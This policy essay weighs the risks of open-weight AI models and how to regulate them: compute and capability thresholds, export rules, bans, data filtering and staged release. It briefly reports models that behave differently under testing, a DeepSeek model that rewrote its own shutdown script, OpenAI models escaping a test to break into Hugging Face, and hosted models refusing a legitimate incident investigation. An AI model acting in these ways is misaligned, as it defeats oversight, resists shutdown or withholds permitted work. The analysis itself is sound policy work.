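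The comparison doesn't separate open-weight from hosted models either, because the four American models in CAISI's evaluation included gpt-oss, whose weights are public. CAISI accepts in its report on GLM-5.2 that good refusals in an open-weight model stop only people who don't modify it. Refusal rates matter more for casual misuse and for people who use the model through a hosting company.

GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek in CAISI's tests. It refused most openly malicious hacking questions, even when testers used known tricks, but it helped with the same kind of work when they stated no bad purpose. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, which is a serious omission because wrong advice stopped so many of Hong's participants.

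Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. OpenAI halved the amount of biology material in gpt-oss's training, but the model scored about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that reduction. Stricter filtering may work better. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that it weakened the targeted abilities of open-weight models that work with proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. But the protection would not necessarily survive further training by a user.

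### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Strict safeguards can also get in the way of defenders, as Hugging Face found during its investigation in July. It wanted to use AI to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events recorded during the intrusion. It first tried hosted models, but the work required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without any of the stolen passwords leaving the company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also reported the failed attempts with hosted models.

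This is the best example supporting the open letter's claim that openness helps defenders. The attacker used a hosted provider's models and the defender used open weights, the reverse of what people usually fear. But reading a log requires less hacking skill than breaking into a network, so Hugging Face did not need the most dangerous model available. A government could restrict models much better at attacking than GLM-5.2 and still leave investigators with GLM-5.2. CAISI thinks GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and a limit low enough to cover it would have taken it away from investigators.

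Hosted providers could fix part of the problem by letting vetted investigators bypass the safeguards. That would not help a company that refuses to send stolen passwords to an outside firm. Hugging Face recommended that defenders have a capable local model ready before an attack, but added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The same episode weakens an argument for holding back open-weight models. AISI regards the time by which they lag behind hosted models as time for defenders to prepare. The lag helps defenders less if safeguards block them, as they blocked Hugging Face.

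In his reply to the letter, published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that broad access was at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. Zhang gives a common reason to expect this in hacking, which is that an attacker needs only one successful route while a defender has to guard them all. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. In defenders' favor, a software company can send a fix to all its customers within days, although many will install it late. The published evidence on hacking shows that open-weight models can carry out simple attacks and can help investigators, but it doesn't settle which side benefits more, because nobody has compared the damage done with the damage prevented.

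Amodei's main example is biology, where he expects defence to be much slower. A sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, whereas a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. More copies of a model would not remove the need to manufacture doses and inject them into millions of people. Amodei's reasoning is stronger than the letter's here, because the letter's argument about finding and fixing weaknesses applies to software and has no close equivalent in an epidemic.

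The data don't yet support the first half of his argument, that a model could make the weapon quick to produce. In Hong's trial, novices using AI mostly failed at much simpler work, although they had older models. His warning is about a future level of ability, so it is a good reason to test for that level before every release, but it gives little reason to restrict a model that is far below it.

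Amodei wants pre-release testing to decide such questions. Testing can establish what a model can do, but not who will use it or how fast hospitals and software companies will react. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

| Threat | Evidence that open weights add risk | Strength | Main gap |
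|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | gpt-oss scored close to existing models; novices with hosted AI did much better on a computer but not clearly better in the laboratory | Weak, and mostly from 2025 models | Large laboratory trials with 2026 open-weight models, and trials with trained biologists |
| Hacking | Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts; GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack | Strong on ability, weak on real damage | Attacks run on private machines leave no provider's records |
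| Fake sexual images, including of children | Well-documented misuse; home computers can run the models, and no provider can monitor them | Strong that the harm is real, moderate on the share due to open weights | Reliable counts, and the share made with local models |
| Malicious requests in general | DeepSeek answered 94 per cent and American models 8 per cent | Strong on weak refusals, weak on added risk | Whether the answers were correct, and available elsewhere |

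## Where should a capability threshold sit, and how should it move?

Any limit on open-weight models short of a total ban has to define which models it covers. A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A capability threshold covers models that reach a set level of some dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks. Operations are easy to count, but the count becomes a poor guide to danger within a year or two. Test results are a better guide, but capability is harder to measure and easier to dispute. The threshold also determines which companies have to comply, so a badly chosen one can protect hosted providers even if nobody meant it to.

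### Counting operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (*Beyond Training* (2026) compares this with other regimes). Tse and colleagues note that developers of openly licensed models in this class must still evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. In the US, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation of January 2025, set the line ten times higher, at 10²⁶, but neither is still in force. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the line in both as a stand-in for a model's capabilities.

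The rule's official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains how to count training operations. In a simple network with N weights, running one piece of training data through the model takes about 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND. For a language model, each token counts as a piece of data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using every weight for every token, would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European line. A model ten times the size, trained on the same text, would take 9 × 10²⁵, just under the American one. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, but not collecting and sorting the data.

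Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because developers fix their computing budget before training, when there is no model to test, so they know in advance whether a rule will apply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours these thresholds, adds that the amount of compute is objective and that a government can act on it before a dangerous ability exists.

### Why a fixed line drifts

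Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates the reduction at between threefold and sixtyfold a year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses the threefold figure for the first stage of training. The table starts with a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and shows how many an equally good model would need in later years.

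| Years later | Operations needed, threefold saving a year | Operations needed, sixtyfold saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

On the slower estimate, a developer could match the original model after two years with about a ninth of the computation, well below the American threshold. The computation needed would fall below the European threshold about a month later. On the faster estimate, it would fall below the European threshold after about seven months. A high-end gaming card can do roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If the trend continued and one card had enough memory, a year of computation on that card could produce the same ability after nine or ten years on the slower estimate, or two and a half on the faster. According to *The Closing Window*, controls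 based on computation would probably be unworkable by then.

Meanwhile, a fixed compute threshold covers more developers over time. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and that each dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations as the year before. Together, these figures imply that the compute used in the largest runs grows almost fivefold a year. If the largest run today used 10²⁶ operations, the largest in two years would use about 2.3 × 10²⁷, and a run of 10²⁶ would cost about half what it does now. By then, a rule written for two or three giant companies would cover many ordinary ones, yet it would miss new models as capable as those that had worried the legislators.

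Developers can also make a model more capable without using many more operations. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and distillation can produce a comparable model for much less than the original cost. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to account for distillation. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by one model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data to its total. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. So a company that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to distil a closed model trained with 10²⁶ would have a total of at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. But a company that copies a rival's model without permission is unlikely to report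 it, and probably doesn't know how many operations the rival used.

The rules also attach no duties to computation at run time, according to the comparison of existing regimes in *Beyond Training*. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly improve through techniques applied after the initial training, including using more computation on each answer. The simplest way to use more is to try again. If Kimi K3's true success rate on AISI's simulated network attack is the one in ten that testers observed, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In a real attack, however, defenders might notice the failed attempts.

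A government can lower the threshold as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* explains that the European Commission can revise the EU's figure without a full vote in Parliament. But to keep pace with threefold annual savings, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ within five years. In theory, 130 gaming cards could do that many operations in a year, so the rule would reach university departments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker's verdict that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* keeps them for a narrower use, as a first screen to pick out models for closer examination. A fairly low threshold does little damage if crossing it only obliges a developer to run some tests, but errors do far more harm if crossing it bars the developer from publishing at all.

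### From a test score to a trigger

Suppose a government decides that nobody may publish a model that can break into company networks by itself. No test measures that directly, so testers need a stand-in, such as AISI's simulated network. The government has to set a threshold score, for instance two complete attacks in ten attempts, and decide what tools the model gets, who runs the test and what happens to a model that reaches the threshold.

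The rule would sometimes make mistakes by chance. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average has a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least twice in ten attempts and being wrongly blocked. A model that succeeds three times in ten on average has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than twice, which would let its developer publish it. With 100 attempts and a line at 20 successes, each mistake would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. At AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2, 100 attempts would cost only about $4,600.

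More attempts can't correct a test that is too easy or testers who don't try hard enough. A model given poor tools or too little time will score below what a determined criminal could get from it. If the model's weights are open, the criminal can also retrain it. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests show only the minimum a modified model could do, so they want testers to attack the weights directly, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the tools or how the model is released. Otherwise, a model could pass its tests and then gain new abilities before release.

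Some models behave differently when they are tested. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one, since a model can hardly break into a network by accident. Testers who have the weights can train the model on the task, which should make an ability harder to miss, though probably not impossible. Compute thresholds avoid this problem because the number of training operations doesn't depend on how the model behaves. For that reason, a cautious regulator might keep a compute screen, so that large models with suspiciously poor results are tested further.

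### Warning lines and lower lines for open weights

Since scores are uncertain, a sensible threshold sits some way below the point of real danger. Tse and colleagues' framework pairs the red lines with yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures. The lines come from a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

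A developer can release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions if the risk stays acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model. Z.ai similarly staged its release of GLM-5.3. Citing the model's potential for misuse, it let vetted security partners examine the model first. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

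The framework sets a lower threshold for open-weight models because nobody can monitor their use and anyone can modify them. That is reasonable in principle, but hosted providers would also like governments to believe it, so the size of the difference matters. Suppose a government will tolerate $100 million of damage a year from any one model. If a hosted provider's monitoring stops three quarters of the harm, the provider could safely offer a model that would do $400 million of damage unmonitored, while the limit for an open-weight model would be $100 million. If the monitoring stops only a fifth, the provider's limit falls to $125 million. In general, the hosted limit is the tolerated damage divided by the share of harm that gets past the monitoring.

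Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a formula, based on the settings in which people will run the model, who might misuse it, what such people could make it do, and how well society could cope. All four are relevant, and a single test score measures only part of this. But two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer that reviews its own model can lean towards release. A hosted provider advising a government could just as easily lean towards restriction by arguing that society isn't ready. This flexibility may be useful for a company's internal decisions, but a law needs a standard that outsiders can check.

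### A line that moves with the best public model

The AI Diffusion Rule contained a threshold designed to move automatically. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, chose that figure partly because smaller models were already in data centres worldwide, so controlling them would have been pointless. The Bureau also expected the next generation of models to make attacks on national security considerably easier.

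The rule didn't cover published weights. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that for now the benefits of open release, including those to small research groups and firms, outweighed the risks. As a result, a developer would normally have been refused a licence to send a powerful model to a company based in Brazil, but could have posted the same weights online for anyone to download, including the Chinese army.

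Closed models weaker than the best published one were also exempt. Somebody who wanted to misuse such a model had no reason to steal it, because a better one was free to download. The rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best public model on a set of widely used benchmarks. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this threshold as floating upwards as developers publish stronger models. To give exporters certainty, the number would not fall when training methods improved.

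That last provision could have undermined the purpose. Suppose a company published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The line for closed models would rise from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶. If methods became three times as efficient over the next year, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would match one that previously needed 6 × 10²⁶. The new model would be clearly better than anything public, yet its owner could export it without a licence.

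A threshold tied to the best public model still has considerable advantages. It rarely restricts an ability that criminals can already download, and companies that are catching up don't pay for tests that the leader has passed. But it needs an absolute risk limit above it, because a publisher in any country can raise it by releasing a more capable model. It should also track dangerous skills instead of the general benchmarks the rule used. Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than on general measures, so a hosted model could fall below the threshold on general ability while still well ahead of any public model at attacking networks.

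The same idea could govern open-weight releases, with developers free to publish any model no more dangerous than those already public. But if the government banned every release above that level, the threshold could rise only through releases abroad, and hosted models would pull further ahead each year. The rule therefore needs a way to raise the threshold, such as letting developers publish a stronger model once it has passed the tests.

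Nobody saw how the 2025 version would work in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Jenner & Block reported that the department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026. It removed the control on model weights and most of the rest of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

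### Lines that protect the companies behind them

Where a limit is set can be evidence of entrenchment. Suppose a rule restricted publishing models that complete more than a set number of steps in AISI's 32-step network attack. The best hosted models averaged 28.5 steps, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 averaged 17 and 11. A limit of 20 would cover neither open-weight model, 15 would cover only Kimi K3, and 10 would cover both. There is a safety case for 15 because the testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems without help. A backer who wanted 10 would have to show what GLM-5.2 lets criminals do that weaker models don't. If the only change at 10 is that models begin to compete seriously with the backer's cheaper products, the limit is probably there to protect those products.

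A threshold can also move with the products of the companies backing it. A rule might require open-weight models to stay six months behind the best hosted ones. This would give defenders time to prepare, but it would delay harmless improvements along with dangerous ones, guaranteeing hosted providers a head start even in translation or bookkeeping, where nobody needs protecting.

Rules based on a model's openness, regardless of its capability, are even harder to defend. By the formula above, restricting every open-weight model and no hosted one would make sense only if hosted providers' monitoring stopped all the harm, or if even the weakest open-weight model were intolerably dangerous, and neither is true. The AI Diffusion Rule had the opposite bias. It exempted published weights, however capable, and burdened hosted companies, although they could still sell access worldwide through apps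 and APIs.

Very low compute thresholds mainly hurt people who pose little threat. About 30 gaming cards running for a year could in theory do 10²³ operations, and a university laboratory could afford that many. If the law also counted the original developer's operations, a student who fine-tuned a large model for an afternoon would cross the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this by exempting modified versions of published models unless the extra training exceeded an allowance of at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. (The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10²⁵, apparently by mistake.) The EU's code of practice treats somebody who modifies a model as its provider only if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That is a better test than counting operations, because a criminal needs very little computation to strip out a model's safeguards.

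### Small firms and small models

Legislators who worry about fixed costs can exempt companies below a certain revenue. Suppose the limit is $100 million in annual sales and compliance costs $5 million a year. The company in the earlier example, with $10 million in sales, would survive. But a company with a 20 per cent profit margin would earn $19.8 million on sales of $99 million and only $15.2 million on sales of $101 million. It would need sales of about $124 million to earn $19.8 million again, so it might well choose not to grow. Phasing in the duties would soften the jump in costs.

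Revenue is an especially poor guide to the danger of open-weight models, because developers earn nothing from the downloads themselves. A large company could also pay a small one to release a model on its behalf, unless the law counted the revenue of partners and parent companies. Exempting low-revenue developers would do little harm while only rich companies could afford to train dangerous models. But the cost of matching a given model is falling at least threefold a year, so smaller companies will eventually be able to afford it too.

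Exemptions based on a model's size fail sooner, because some harmful models are already small. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or even 10²⁴, would probably miss nearly all of them. Specialised biological models raise a similar problem, since they can be good at designing proteins without being able to hold a conversation. Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general one. The capability this threshold corresponds to will also change over time, but it at least targets the particular danger.

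## Would the restriction work, and would a milder rule do?

A limit on open-weight models protects people only if it stops someone who would otherwise have used a model to do harm. If that person can ignore the limit while everyone else loses a cheap model, hosted providers gain customers and nobody is safer. A limit that stops some attackers may still go too far, because a milder measure might stop as many while restricting lawful users less. Judges ask much the same question when deciding whether a trade rule is necessary.

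### Who the rule would stop

To work out a rule's reach, legislators can identify who would do the damage, check whether the rule binds that person, find out whether copies of the model are already circulating, and judge whether developers abroad will keep releasing equally good models.

In Anthropic's July post, Amodei in effect took the first two steps when he conceded that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers. That reasoning doesn't cover every danger. Testers have found Chinese models much easier than American ones to hijack, meaning to make them follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Several also write less secure code for some users than for others, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). The likely victim of these flaws is the business using the model, so a ban on business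 use would apply to the right people, although a company could also protect itself by checking the code and keeping the model away from its passwords.

| Source of the danger | Ban on use by American businesses | Ban on American download sites and hosts | Ban on publication by American developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal abroad with a powerful machine | No effect | Little effect, since foreign sites have copies | Works only for new American models |
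| A criminal who rents American servers | No effect | Works until the criminal finds a foreign host | Works only for new American models |
| A flaw in a Chinese model that a business uses | Works for businesses that obey | Works for businesses without a copy | No effect |
| Someone making fake sexual images at home | No effect | Slows new downloads | No effect on models already out |

Copies of the models at issue are already widely circulated. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that a company can run its copy on machines with no outside connection, where regulators can't see it. Companies also fine-tune and compress these models and mix in their own data, until it is hard to tell whether the result is still the foreign model or a new domestic one. Inspectors enforcing a ban on a named model would have to decide this for every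 modified copy.

Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Lawfare, 2026) compares model weights with the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress paid to remove from rural American networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, but approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years, even though inspectors can find the physical machines. Sharma argues that a government cannot embargo or rip out weights in the same way. She adds that a ban on downloads may not be lawful, and says this is why every limit Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing.

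Two later Lawfare essays take up the same difficulty. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. In November, Meyers and two co-authors (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could implement a ban at all.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the philosopher Mark MacCarthy (2026) argues that critics exaggerate the difficulty of enforcing a ban. He points to two chokepoints subject to American law: platforms such as Hugging Face, where people download weights, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where they run them. He expects a ban to push a dangerous model underground, where most companies and ordinary users would avoid it.

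How far he is right depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3's 1.4-terabyte file takes about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, and a private machine able to run it costs tens of thousands of pounds. Many criminals would have to rent servers, so a rule on cloud companies would at least send them abroad. A compressed model with 27 billion weights downloads in 20 minutes and runs on a good home computer, so people can use it without a cloud company.

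MacCarthy also compares a ban on model weights with gun bans, which have improved public safety although some criminals still get guns. But each gun has to be made and smuggled, whereas one hidden copy of a model can supply everybody. Copyright, another of his examples, is a closer comparison, and piracy continues despite it. A ban could still deter people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble to find one.

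He accepts that American law cannot easily reach developers and hosts abroad, where the strongest open-weight developers are. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models, and all four are Chinese. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a Chinese clampdown since January 2025 but that releases have continued. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

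American limits may strengthen China's reasons for openness. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes China's support for open weights as partly a hedge against American bans on selling it computing hardware. However, Sharma reported in September that Beijing was considering export controls on its labs' most advanced weights. According to AsiaOne, the draft controls that followed in October would exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

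If a rule binds only American companies, some of their customers will go elsewhere. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that this happened in June, when an order led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models for 18 days and gave a boost to Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models. An export rule also does little about misuse at home, as an article on Just Security points out.

As a rough calculation, suppose a quarter of the damage done with Chinese open-weight models comes from people who depend on American download sites or clouds, and half of those people would find a foreign substitute. A ban on American hosting would then prevent an eighth of the damage. Nagle and Yue's lower estimate is that customers would have paid an extra $350 million in 2025 without open-weight models. If the ban cost lawful users that much, the models would have to enable more than $2.8 billion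 of damage a year for the ban to prevent more than it cost. The shares are invented, and Nagle and Yue's figure covers all open-weight models in a smaller market than today's. Still, a rule that prevents only a small share of the damage needs a greater danger to justify it.

### Changing the model before release

Developers can try to make a model less dangerous before anyone downloads it, starting by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss made little difference to its biology scores, while AISI had more success with models that work with proteins. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that filtering seems to last best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and works less well on narrow topics or simple tendencies such as toxic language.

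In one successful 2025 study, O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the text used to train models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training computation, though it also removed many harmless documents. The models then resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on dangerous biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

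By the 6ND formula, that much further training takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a day and a half on one gaming card. So computing power is no obstacle, at least for a model this small. The attacker would instead struggle to find hundreds of millions of tokens of the right text, which would stop a beginner but perhaps not a government laboratory. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody pasted into the prompt, for example from a web search.

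Filtering is poorly suited to hacking because finding a flaw to fix it requires much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. A developer that filtered attack techniques out of the training data would probably produce a model that was also worse at defence. There is still little evidence on whether filtering can separate attack skills from defensive ones.

Tamper-resistant training instead simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the dangerous skill comes back slowly or not at all. *Open Technical Problems* says that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them burdensome. Even that is hard, because only one person or group has to do the work. If a skilled group spends six months stripping a model's safeguards and posts the result, a beginner can download it the same day. Thousands of open-weight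 text models with their safeguards disabled are already available.

The stripped models do answer dangerous questions. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, asked one how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. The answer may not have worked, since bad advice was one of the things that held back the novices in Hong's laboratory trial.

In his post, Amodei mentions a newer approach, modular training, which Anthropic has worked on with the company AE Studio. It aims to concentrate knowledge of a dangerous subject in one part of the network, which the developer can remove before publishing the weights. One training run could then produce a complete hosted model for vetted researchers and a reduced one for everybody else. Unlike filtering, this would not require the developer to find every dangerous document in advance. Amodei calls the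 research promising but gives no results, so legislators shouldn't yet count on it. The reduced model would also have to pass the same tampering tests as any other.

### Testing and releasing in stages

A developer can also offer a model through a hosted service before publishing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have recalled published weights, which is the main argument for hosting a model first. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, which left only 11 days to discover problems of this kind. A hosted period reveals surprising behaviour and common misuse, but it is less likely to reveal what a skilled attacker could do with the weights, because safeguards are on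 and the attacker can't yet retrain the model.

Tests can fill that gap if they copy the conditions a model will run in after release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in November 2026 and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them. The filters stay on the provider's servers when somebody downloads the weights, so testing only the hosted version would have missed most of the problem.

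DeepSeek published a new release policy about a week later, on 3 December. It requires separate approval for hosted access and for publishing weights. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading hosted ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open-weight one in a given area can be released under standard procedures. A model that equals or beats the best open-weight one needs testing without guardrails and approval from an ethics committee. If it also matches the leading hosted models in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only after showing that the remaining risk is safely below its red lines. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will not release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable.

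This is much milder than a ban, and it covers a developer that American law can't easily bind. But it is a promise by a company that benefits from releasing its models, and it rests on expert judgement with no fixed numbers. Comparing a model with the best open-weight one also brings back the moving-baseline problem.

Governments could make tests compulsory. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes giving every highly capable model the same tests and making access to the American market depend on the results. China could hardly call the principle unfair, because its own internet regulator already screens AI models, including foreign ones, for forbidden content before the public can use them. The restriction would then depend on a model's abilities instead of its country of origin, and most models would presumably pass.

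A compulsory test still ends in a ban on the models that fail, as MacCarthy acknowledges, and this ban is just as hard to enforce on copies abroad. Amodei accepts this and writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese government taking part. He thinks that government might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons made with AI, because China would be a victim too. A purely American test would still help, though less. It would stop American developers from being the first to publish a model with a dangerous ability and would give defenders warning about foreign models.

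### Controls outside the model

Some measures work whichever AI model a criminal uses, or if they use none. Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and most people would have to order it, as participants in Hong's trial did. DNA suppliers can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign known toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and screening software missed many of them. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work as toxins.

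The researchers used computers to judge which toxins would work and did not make them. A larger weakness is that screening by 80 per cent of suppliers doesn't stop 80 per cent of attackers, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening therefore needs to be a legal duty for nearly every supplier, including sellers of machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench. Such a duty would place no burden on open-weight developers and give hosted providers no advantage.

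Faster patching protects against hacking roughly as screening protects against biological misuse. Given the half-year lag in hacking skill, a company that fixes its software within a month of a warning can be ready before the new ability is available without safeguards, but a hospital whose scanners run software that nobody updates will be exposed however long the lag is. Patching also protects against hosted models, including the OpenAI models that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. However, it depends on thousands of organisations acting, and Kimi K3 could already attack small, weakly defended networks in tests.

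The government can also punish harmful use. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, used the phrase "regulate conduct, not code" in arguing against a ban on Chinese models. In February 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children, with a sentence of up to five years. Police can enforce this kind of law against someone with a private machine if they have a reason to search it. Such a law addresses the harm for which the evidence against open weights is clearest, without restricting general-purpose models.

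Penalties deter people who have something to lose and think the police might catch them. They will do little to deter a foreign intelligence service or an attacker who expects to die. They also come after the damage, which is tolerable for fraud, where a court can order compensation, but not for an epidemic.

### Antitrust relief in exchange for open weights

On 23 October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, proposed a measure that would increase the supply of open-weight models. The leading American labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Competitors normally risk prosecution or lawsuits for such agreements. The proposal, by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, would grant the protection only to labs that commit to releasing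 capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passes an independent risk evaluation.

They argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American labs release open models only occasionally and unpredictably. A company can't plan a product around a model that may have no successor. If American labs published regularly, independent hosts could compete to serve their models, which would push prices towards the cost of computing.

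The trade addresses entrenchment more directly than the other measures here. A lab that wanted legal room to coordinate with its rivals would have to help create a cheap competitor to its own products, so its willingness to accept would be some evidence of how much it valued the security cooperation. The evaluation also comes before publication, when a dangerous result can still affect the decision to publish.

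Much depends on how "capable" is defined. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best hosted models in early December. An American lab that published only models a year old would therefore be about nine months behind the best Chinese open-weight model, and few customers would switch. If it published much newer models, it would give up more revenue and might decline the safe harbour, since the proposal doesn't require labs to claim it. The labs also fear that open weights would make their models easier to copy. And if the largest labs could lawfully meet to discuss distillation, they could use the same meetings to agree on how to keep smaller rivals out.

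The proposal would do nothing directly about a dangerous Chinese release. It might lead American businesses to use Chinese models less, which matters for hidden flaws and hijacking, but Amodei's point about attackers still applies.

### When stopping a release is justified

All these milder measures can fail, and once a model is published, its developer can't go back to the stricter option. *Open Technical Problems* reports that OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, about 100,000 a day. If a developer discovered a dangerous ability a week after a release on that scale, the model would already have been downloaded about 700,000 times, though many of those downloads might be repeats. The GPT-4o episode shows that developers do overlook serious problems before release.

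Controls outside the model also take time to build, so a good case for stopping a release may justify only a delay until a milder measure is in place. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would add a 0.5 per cent chance each year of an epidemic costing $500 billion, an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year, and would be worth $1 billion a year to lawful users. Suppose also that a government could get nearly every DNA supplier to screen orders within 18 months, and that this would cut the added risk by nine-tenths. If the model were published now, its expected losses would exceed its benefits by $2.25 billion over those 18 months. After that, the expected loss would be $250 million a year, a quarter of the benefit, and the government should let the release go ahead.

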